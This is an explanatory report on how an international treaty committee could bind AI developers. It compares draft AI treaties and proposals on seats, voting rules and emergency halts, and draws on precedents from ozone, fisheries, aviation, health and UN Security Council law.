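# Treaty committees with binding powers over AI developers: seats, votes and legitimacy

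## What would such a committee be, and does one exist for AI?

A treaty committee with binding powers over AI developers would be a standing body of governments, set up by international agreement, that could decide what companies and state laboratories may do when they build the most capable AI models. Its decisions would legally bind both the governments and the developers. As of December 2026, no such committee with worldwide reach exists, though several groups have drafted AI treaties that would create one. Other fields, including nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons, have had comparable bodies for decades. The closest existing example for AI is the European Union's regulator, whose powers cover only models on the EU market.

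One case will serve throughout. A company is some weeks into training a new model. Its staff test the half-finished model and find that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. More training may make it more dangerous. Stopping costs money, and perhaps a lead over a rival that is training something similar in another country. The company might halt on its own, or its government might order it to. But suppose neither does, or suppose other governments have no way of knowing whether either did. Somebody else would then need the authority to order a halt, and the proposal is to give that authority to a committee of states. (The company in the example is a frontier developer, the usual term for a company or state project that trains the most capable models.)

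### The three organs

Treaty organisations usually divide their work among three organs. The conference of the parties is the meeting of all state parties, the countries that have accepted the treaty. It sets policy, approves the budget and in most cases elects the committee. The committee, which drafters often call a council or a board, consists of some or all of the state parties and makes decisions between conferences. The secretariat, a permanent staff under a director-general, collects information, prepares the committee's papers and carries out the governments' decisions.

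The names vary a good deal. The constitution of the International Refugee Organization, an agency for people displaced by the Second World War, is a fairly typical example (the National Library of New Zealand keeps a 1947 copy online). Its conference was called the General Council, and each member had one representative and one vote. An Executive Committee had to convene it at least once a year, and twice a year for the first three years. On request, the Director-General had to call a special session within thirty days.

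A smaller body that meets more often is useful because thirty days is a long time to wait when a training run is already under way. In this report's running example, the secretariat would receive the test results from the company, its government or an inspector, and its staff would judge whether they crossed a threshold set by the treaty or the committee. If they did, the committee would meet and vote on a halt. The conference might not consider the matter until its next session, when it could review whether the threshold was set correctly.

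### Binding rulings and recommendations

A binding ruling creates a legal duty to comply. If the committee orders a halt to training and the government of the country where the model is being trained refuses, that government breaches the treaty, and the other parties may respond in whatever ways the treaty allows. If the halt is only a recommendation, the government can refuse without breaching the treaty, although it may suffer politically.

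A binding ruling does not by itself switch off a computer, because there may be no one to enforce it. Treaties also usually place duties on states, so the host government would normally have to use its own law to order the company to comply. The exception is a ruling with direct effect, which binds people or companies without any further national law.

A decision's label also doesn't settle whether it binds. The *APHCA Agreement*, the founding treaty of a regional livestock commission under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has a procedure for "recommendations". A member that objects within 90 days of notification has no obligation to give effect to the recommendation, but it cannot sit on any subsidiary body created to implement it. This implies that a member that doesn't object in time does have an obligation. The recommendation is in effect a binding rule with an opt-out, a right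 to escape a majority decision by objecting within a fixed time. An opt-out of that length might suit a technical standard that takes effect next year, but it would be useless for the halt, because the company could finish training before the objection period ran out.

### Why not put the rules in the treaty?

Governments could in principle write every rule into the treaty and do without a committee, but the rules would then be slow to change. State parties have to negotiate an amendment, and then each government has to ratify it, which often means a vote in the national legislature.

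A treaty on AI with a fixed text would go out of date quickly. Suppose a treaty bars any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without permission. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of the run.) Suppose also, for illustration, that better methods each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could reach the ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10²⁵. The limit would no longer cover the models its drafters had in mind unless it were lowered, which a committee could do by a vote.

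Governments agree to follow the committee's rules before seeing them, which is why they care so much about who sits on it and how it votes.

Updating a limit also differs from ordering a halt. A new limit applies to every developer, and the committee can debate it for weeks. A halt applies to one company in one country, is based on evidence that may be only a few days old, and concerns a model that no treaty text could have named in advance. A government might well grant the first power but refuse the second, so it matters which one a proposal includes.

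### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United Nations has two bodies for AI, both advisory. One is a 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve in February 2026 over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) noted that this was the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting devoted to governing AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft of both bodies' rules, confined them to non-military AI. In the running case, the panel might describe the danger in a report and the Dialogue might discuss it, very likely after the model was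 finished.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a treaty that places duties on states. It provides for a conference of the parties, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the text. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026), writing in August, reported that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

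The newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is Chinese in origin. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in that city. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists the 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the United States nor any EU member state is on the list. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

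WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that implements them, while most organisations have three. All members belong to the Council, so it serves as both conference and committee, although it may create smaller bodies. According to Magliveras, members first seek consensus, which means that a decision passes if nobody formally objects. If every effort at consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can carry the decision, provided that at least two thirds of all members are present.

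A minority of members can decide. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough if nobody abstains. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which falls short of two thirds.) With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes are enough. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that one vote could decide in an organisation of three. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, because if both voted, both would have to agree.

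A decision by WAICO's Council apparently could not bind anyone to stop training a model. The functions Magliveras describes in his article-by-article review include matching supply with demand among members, building AI skills, encouraging open-source work and aligning "governance rules and technical standards", all in the civilian domain. The only continuing obligation he identifies for members is to pay their annual contributions. He thinks WAICO might one day produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, but he points to no article that gives the Council authority to impose them. His view is therefore better read as a guess about what members may later agree to than as a description of a power they have already conferred. An article on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, starts from China's original proposal of July 2025 and argues for a stronger treaty body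 with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Specialists on China mostly expect the organisation to matter in other ways. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Central European research institute, Veronika Blablová suggests WAICO largely brings together projects that China already runs with individual developing countries. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, thinks training officials and setting technical standards can gradually shape what governments accept as good practice. Both may be right, but neither effect would stop the training run in the example. The American companies that train many of the strongest models are also outside the membership.

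WAICO is also not yet fully in operation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to do so. Even China, which proposed the organisation and will host it, took more than fifteen months to get from proposal to ratification, which gives some idea of how long a treaty amendment on AI might take.

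A different group of governments has asked for something closer to a regulator. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A day later the journalist Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The two groups overlap, since Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are founding members of WAICO and also signed the call.

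In the running case, the institution described in that request could define the threshold, help establish that the model had crossed it, and summon governments to a meeting. The leaders did not ask for anyone at the meeting to have the power to order a halt. The request may have been the most that 20 governments could agree on, or they may have meant to leave the question for negotiation. They called for exploring a standard-setter with the right to convene governments, and states would have to grant further authority to create a committee with binding powers.

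Companies have meanwhile made voluntary promises. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, which the running case requires. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The objection seems fair with respect to the halt, because a voluntary promise to build a shutdown mechanism gives no outside body the right to order its use.

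On the same day, governments issued their own text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which they accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It is unclear whether the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would share a body. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes them as drifting apart over the summer of 2026, while company leaders gained seats at the G7 and on a new commission alongside heads of state. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, but only China has joined WAICO, and neither had signed the September call when Stanciuc counted the names.

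## What do the draft AI treaties say about seats and votes?

The leaders who signed the September 2026 call left open who could order a halt. Between 2023 and early 2026, private researchers wrote four texts that either are draft treaties or include one, and three of them specify who would sit on the committee and how many votes a decision would take. None is in force. OpenAI and its critics have since put forward plans with more political backing but much less detail.

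### 2023: a limit, with the committee left for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft written at the AI company Conjecture, would have states ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these limits, but the draft sets up no committee and has no rule for how the meeting decides. The parties only promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would later adjust both limits and could lift the ban if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

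Until then, the power to stop a training run stays with each government. Every party must prepare and test an emergency plan that can halt a run before it crosses the limit or just after. If the government in the running example did nothing, the others could report the matter to the UN Security Council or open negotiations, but they would have no body of their own to take it to.

### September 2025: fifteen seats and majority rule

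Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that included the missing committee. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law" and its numbers as best guesses.

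The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the usual three organs. Each party has one vote in the conference. The conference adopts the budget and elects most members of the committee, which the treaty calls the Executive Council. But it can revise the treaty's annexes only if the council recommends the change.

*Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty gives the council 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). The conference fills the other ten for two-year terms, taking geographic balance into account. The Security Council has the same split of seats, but no member of the treaty's council has a veto. Each member has one vote, ten members make a quorum, and most decisions require a majority. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General requires two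 thirds.

The required majority varies in a way that looks accidental. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs a majority of the council, so presumably eight votes. A lasting change to the training limits needs only a majority of those present and voting, once the council has tried for 24 hours to reach consensus. With a bare quorum of ten, six votes would be enough, or fewer if some members abstained. Changing a limit that applies to every developer in the world can therefore take fewer votes than inspecting one site. The Director-General can also change the limits alone for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk.

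Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government has to report the run to the agency in advance. The run is approved if the agency doesn't reply within thirty days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. If monitoring later finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs.

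The article gives the pause power to the agency without naming an organ. Pauses aren't among the council's listed votes, so the secretariat would probably issue the order and the council would consider it afterwards, if at all.

The company in the running case should never get that far, because its training run would be illegal from the start. MIRI's *Summary* of its later draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, ten times the ban's threshold. A developer would need an exemption to train at that scale, which requires the votes of two thirds of the council and a judgement by the Director-General that the activity is safe. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so an exemption for a general-purpose model would be hard to justify. The council would therefore spend more time enforcing the ban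 and deciding on exemptions than halting runs.

Changing the council itself would be very hard, because a single party can block any amendment. A third of the parties must support an amendment before it is formally considered, and then all of them must accept it. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A majority of the council could tighten the limits on short notice, but the parties would probably have to keep the council at 15 seats even if that turned out to be the wrong number.

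The draft leaves how the ten elected seats are divided among regions to an Annex A, which the drafters didn't write out. As a result, readers can't tell from the text whether the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, all essential to making AI chips, would usually have a seat.

### November 2025: two seats and two vetoes

Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft keeps the training limits but cuts the council from fifteen members to two, the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the secretariat.

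The conference of the parties is no longer a governing organ. The text gives countries outside the council no vote, but they can raise concerns, request inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council may also invite some of them to its discussions.

The same shift appears throughout the document. A challenge inspection now needs both council members' approval, so either could refuse one on its own soil. Two thirds of the council used to decide on exemptions from the training ban, but now the technical body grants them and either country can veto them. The council's members pay for the regular budget, which all parties would have shared under the September draft.

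The November draft also treats training between the two limits differently. Above 10²² FLOP, a run can start only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. Under the September draft, a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within a month. A Canadian hospital group training a mid-sized model would need a signature from each country's inspectors, unless the technical body had relaxed the rule for medical work. The November technical body must also pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, whereas the September agency had to keep declared runs confidential unless it found a breach.

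The amendment rule may matter most to parties other than the United States and China. Under the September draft, any party could block an amendment. Now an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it, so the two could rewrite every other party's obligations. An objecting government could leave on twelve months' notice. But during those months it would have to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips above a size that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. For the Netherlands or South Korea, that would mean giving up a large industry.

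Scher and colleagues argue for the new structure but don't explain why they dropped the old one. They say the United States and China lead AI development by a wide margin, and no agreement can work without both. In their view, a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else did. They also think the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties are needed to change it. And because the two governments don't trust each other, each will insist on using its own people and intelligence services to check compliance.

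These reasons support giving the United States and China a strong position, but they are less convincing as reasons for giving nobody else a vote. The drafters seem aware of this, since they write that they don't want to prejudge who joins the council and expect that other states with power over AI development may be included. MIRI seemed less sure of this in May 2026, when its summary described a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two. The draft also has no procedure for admitting a third member. Presumably the first two would have to agree on an amendment, and the new member would then also hold a veto, so each addition would make decisions harder. A new member still wouldn't get a say over individual training runs, because the clause on written approval names the United States and China rather than the council's members.

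The draft's requirement that the two countries agree also protects the ban from short-term pressure to loosen it, but the ban would weaken if they deadlocked over lowering the limit. A fixed limit becomes looser as training methods improve, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The draft's restrictions on research into better training methods should slow this down, though they concede that some progress may be impossible to stop.

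The commentary says the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board. The reference must be to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. That board has 35 members and decides by majority vote, so the comparison would have suited the September council far better. The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which the commentary also cites, are a closer match for the commentary's council because they left each side to verify the other.

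### January 2026: votes by investment

MIRI wants to stop the most advanced AI from being built. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead describes a plan for building it jointly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation it is modelled on, and warns that many of the specifics are surely wrong.

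Members would invest in a common project, contract one or more companies to do the work, and agree not to train AI models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP elsewhere without the organisation's permission. The organisation could change that limit, which is a thousand times MIRI's. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in later, and the plan encourages China to do so. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

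Countries vote according to their share of the equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, which mainly means they haven't trained above the limit without permission. Countries and companies that join later can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes. Every country with more than 1% of the investment has a representative on the board of governors, which is this plan's committee.

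Most decisions take a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fixing the basic values that developers train into it. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The author defends the American majority as the more feasible option, arguing that Washington is more likely to consent to a plan that leaves it in control of daily business, and that if the project fell through, the likely alternative would be American domination of AI anyway. The rule for major decisions then limits American power on the questions that matter most.

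The second test is missing from the draft treaty in the note's appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, but it would let the United States reach two thirds with the help of later investors and without any other founder. The United States might even reach two thirds alone, because the draft doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds.

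The proposal includes safeguards besides votes, in case the United States seizes the project once it has succeeded. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the full set. The note doesn't explain whether one founder could use the kill switches against the wishes of the rest. If so, each of the nine founders, including New Zealand, would have a blunt form of veto.

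The plan is also vague about who can halt a training run. Pausing the project's own training isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide it alone. But the appendix requires a supermajority to agree on a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for going further, and the members could include rules for a halt in it. The author concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

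### 2026: a US-led forum, and a reply

OpenAI, one of the companies that a committee would regulate, has made its own proposals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the AI Impact Summit early in the year that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In June, OpenAI wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

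That last phrase comes close to the halt in the running case. But as the company described the institution in more detail, it said less about halting anything. At the G7 summit in France later in June, Altman called for a forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks. China's place was also in doubt by then. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relays reports that the company heads at the summit wanted a coalition without China. A source attributed this position to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in particular.

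Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that it would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, and would act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published on OpenAI's site, quotes Altman's central sentence, that the forum would make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

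So the forum would enforce its standards mainly through access to the best models. A country that ignored the standards could lose that access, which is a serious threat to a country that has no such models of its own. It is a much weaker threat to the company in the running case, which is making the model. Lehane looks to American law to control developers, with federal legislation as the foundation of the international framework. Neither text specifies the number of seats, the voting rule, or who would decide that a participant had broken the rules. "US-led" might mean anything from chairing the meetings to holding a veto.

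In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on technical standards, including for AI that improves itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). In a policy statement that month, the company promised to argue for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", but it didn't propose a body to decide this.

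The industry's plans drew criticism from two sides. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 leaders to accept the offer that company heads had made at the June summit, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the results are enforceable. The law professor Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, objected that Altman had left the United Nations out of his July article. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they concede that the UN's process is slow but say that in it "every country has a seat at the table". By late September Altman was due to brief the Security Council, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026).

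They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that starts without waiting for a universal treaty. Committed states, including middle powers such as the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Singapore, would launch it together with scientific institutions, civil society and responsible companies. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run but could start without them. In MIRI's proposal, by contrast, the two superpowers agree first and then bring in the others.

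Chesterman and Hall insist that voluntary commitments are no substitute for public authority, but none of the tasks they list for the agency would let it give orders to a company. It would gather evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments build up regulators and share information about risks. It would not license every model. They don't describe its seats or votes either. An opinion article has little room for those details, but their objection to Altman is about who gets to decide, so their agency needs a voting rule as much as his forum does.

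### The designs compared

| Design | Members | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions | Emergency power | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | All parties, in a yearly conference; no committee yet | Not stated | Not stated | Each state's own plan for halting a run | States, which must control developers |
| If Anyone Builds It, September 2025 | 15: five permanent, ten elected | Majority | Two thirds for the Director-General and exemptions; no party opposed for amendments | Director-General can change limits for 30 days; agency can pause runs | States, which must control developers |
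| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | United States and China at first | Both must agree | Both must agree, even on amendments | The same 30-day power; technical body can pause runs; either member can veto | States, which must control developers |
| Forethought, January 2026 | Countries with over 1% of investment; United States has 52% of equity | Majority of votes | Two thirds of votes, plus two thirds of founders in the main text only | No special vote; founders have access to kill switches | Member states; others lose AI trade if they train without permission |
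| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Governments, experts and others | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Participants, as the price of access |
| Chesterman and Hall, July 2026 | Willing states first, with scientists, civil society and companies | Not stated | Not stated | None listed | Nobody, judging by the listed tasks |

None of these texts expressly requires a committee vote to halt a dangerous run. In both MIRI drafts, the agency's staff would most likely give the order, and in the later one either superpower could then cancel it. Leaving the order to staff may be sensible, since they can act within hours and a council of fifteen probably can't. But it means that disputes over seats in these designs are mostly about other powers: moving the limits, granting exemptions, approving inspections, and choosing the Director-General, whose staff would give the order.

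## How can a committee bind a state that voted against the decision?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) cites a 1927 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice, which held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". A strict reading would let any government escape a committee's decision by voting against it.

Treaty drafters ask states to consent in advance. When a state ratifies the treaty, it accepts rules on who votes, what majority they need and which subjects they may decide. A later decision that follows those rules binds the state even if it voted no. The consent covers only the powers set out in the treaty, so a state that lets a committee change the limit on training runs hasn't agreed to let it tax chip factories.

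Suppose an AI treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its committee votes to lower the cap to 10²³. One party votes against the change. A company in that country is planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the old cap allows and the new one forbids. Scher and colleagues rate the H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion operations a second. A thousand of these chips, running at half that rate, would finish the run in about twelve days. Whether the company can complete it legally therefore depends on when the decision takes effect as well as on whether it binds the country. Existing treaties use three main techniques to bind dissenting states, and these would have quite different results for this company.

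### Majority decisions with no escape

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best-known rule for binding a state that voted against a decision. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. This power belongs to the meeting of all parties, though a treaty could give it to a smaller committee. Fitzmaurice (2023), in a report for the Institute of International Law, explains that states began to set up such meetings under environmental treaties after the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference, to manage the treaties more efficiently and flexibly.

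Paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Ozone Secretariat, sets out the procedure. The parties work from a scientific and technical assessment, and the secretariat must send them any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. At the meeting, they must make every effort to reach consensus. As a last resort, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

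If 150 parties vote and 100 of them are developing countries, those 100 could supply the required two thirds by themselves, but the adjustment would still fail without at least 26 of the 50 industrialised countries. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the original rule required the two thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users. In a 1990 amendment, also published by the Secretariat, the parties replaced that test with a majority in each of the two groups.

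Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment binds all parties, and those that voted against it have no right to object. It takes effect six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the official text, notifies the parties, unless the decision sets another date. In December 1995, the Meeting of the Parties lowered one figure from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent in the formula that limits a group of refrigerants. The change took effect for every party on 5 August 1996. Lowering a FLOP cap would similarly mean changing a figure.

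Parties can adjust the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to consider this restriction. A similar clause would let the committee change the FLOP figure, but not start regulating research into better training methods if the treaty had left that out.

The Montreal Protocol's double-majority vote has probably never decided an adjustment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, held from 1990 to 2018, and legal writers generally report that the parties adopted all of them by consensus. The voting rule may still have had an effect, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to settle. But there is no recorded example of a country losing such a vote and then complying, which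 is the evidence a designer of an AI committee would most want.

Under the Montreal rule, the dissenting party in the cap example would have no legal way to avoid the new cap. Its company, however, would learn of the proposal at least six months before the vote and have another six months before the cap applied, enough time to complete its twelve-day run fifteen times. An AI treaty could copy the majority rule but shorten the delay, since the Montreal text already lets the parties set an earlier date.

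### Decisions with an opt-out

Fisheries organisations have given their members an opt-out for decades, and in 1995 the use of one led to an armed confrontation between allies.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization sets catch limits for waters beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. Early in 1995 its members voted to give the European Union 3,400 tonnes of that year's Greenland halibut. The organisation's treaty gave members sixty days to object. The EU objected in March and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. The treaty permitted this, so the organisation could not legally hold Spanish and Portuguese boats to the original limit.

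Canada then acted alone. Guzman recounts that its vessels seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters 245 nautical miles off Newfoundland. The two sides agreed on how to manage the fish only after a tense standoff. The organisation has since made objecting harder. Under amendments in force since 2017, an objecting member must give its reasons and say what it will do instead, and a panel can examine the objection.

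The treaty on civil aviation makes it legally easy for a state to opt out of a standard, but doing so can be expensive. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote and attaches them to the treaty as annexes. A standard normally takes effect about three months after the council sends it to the member states, unless a majority of them register disapproval. A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell the organisation how its own practice differs, within sixty days if the council has amended an existing standard. Other countries don't have to recognise the safety certificates of aircraft that fall below the minimum standards, so an airline could lose its foreign routes. States have no right to depart from the rules of the air over the high seas.

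Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, also bind states that don't reject them by a deadline. RNZ (2025) reports that the organisation's members adopted amendments by consensus in 2024. On 18 July 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the United States had rejected them. According to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the amendments would have become binding on the country unless the government rejected them by the following day, even though the United States was leaving the organisation. Italy's health minister also wrote to decline them on 18 July, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne.

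The United States joined the consensus on the amendments in 2024, then opted out after its government changed. A committee that allows opt-outs therefore can't count even on the states that voted yes until the deadline has passed. But an opt-out rule also binds any state that doesn't object in time, whereas if the amendments had required ratification, the new administration could have kept the United States out by doing nothing.

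The episode also shows the opposition that a committee with much weaker powers may face. In their joint statement, published by HHS, the secretaries of health and state promised that "unelected global actors" would not dictate American health policy. HHS also claimed that the amended rules would let the World Health Organization order lockdowns and travel restrictions. *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts called this claim "entirely untrue". An AI committee would have the power to order a company to stop, so its opponents could object to its powers without exaggerating them.

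In the cap example, the dissenting party would object, keep the old limit of 10²⁴ and let its company go ahead. Every other party's developers would have to stay below 10²³, and they would surely ask their own governments to object too. Under the halibut treaty, one objection gave the other members extra time to object, and if a majority did so, the measure bound nobody. An opt-out can work for an air-safety standard because a country that ignores it mostly hurts its own airlines. But a training cap matters most in a state with a developer that wants to exceed it, and that state is the most likely to opt out.

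### A general duty to obey

The UN Charter goes further than either method. In Article 25, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". There is no period for objections, and a decision can take effect as soon as the Council adopts it.

Most states bound by a Security Council decision have no vote on it, because the Council has only fifteen members. A binding measure needs nine votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. The Council must normally first find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Guzman writes that only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, the part on such threats, are binding. The International Court of Justice took a wider view in 1971, when it held that Article 25 isn't limited to that chapter. The difference would probably matter little for a training cap, since a Council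 that wanted states to comply would cite Chapter VII anyway.

Guzman calls the Council the closest thing the world has to a global legislature, but he shows how selectively it has used its power. He cites a count of 477 Chapter VII resolutions since 1946, only 21 of them from the Cold War. With few exceptions they have targeted small, weak or unpopular states, and almost all have dealt with a particular conflict. Some have been more like legislation. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Council ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. That resolution is a better precedent for a worldwide training cap than the Council's measures against single countries.

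If the Security Council itself lowered the cap to 10²³, the dissenting party would have to comply from the date in the resolution, and its company might have fewer than twelve days. The duty would also override conflicting treaties, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives priority to Charter obligations. But if the dissenting party were the United States or China, it could veto the resolution.

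An AI treaty could instead include its own version of Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which the parties promise to carry out whatever the new committee decides. This would bind the parties to one another just as firmly, but it wouldn't bind states outside the treaty or take priority over other agreements as the Charter does. The promise would also be much broader than the one the Montreal Protocol requires. A government can estimate what it might lose by ratifying a power to adjust one number, but a promise to obey all decisions about dangerous AI could cover almost anything the technology becomes.

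### Does consent to a procedure count?

Lawyers disagree about how far these methods depart from the old rule. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the innovations in environmental treaties remain broadly within the principle of consent, and then asks whether they should remain there. On this view, the dissenting party in the cap example has little reason to complain, because it knew about the voting clause before it ratified the treaty.

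Guzman thinks requiring consent does real damage. If any state can refuse a new rule, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass, and a state that holds out can demand something in return for agreeing. He argues that a good rule that states sometimes break is still better than no rule, in response to the usual defence of consent, that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. His example is the ban on war crimes, which armies violate in almost every war but which is still worth having if it reduces the number of crimes.

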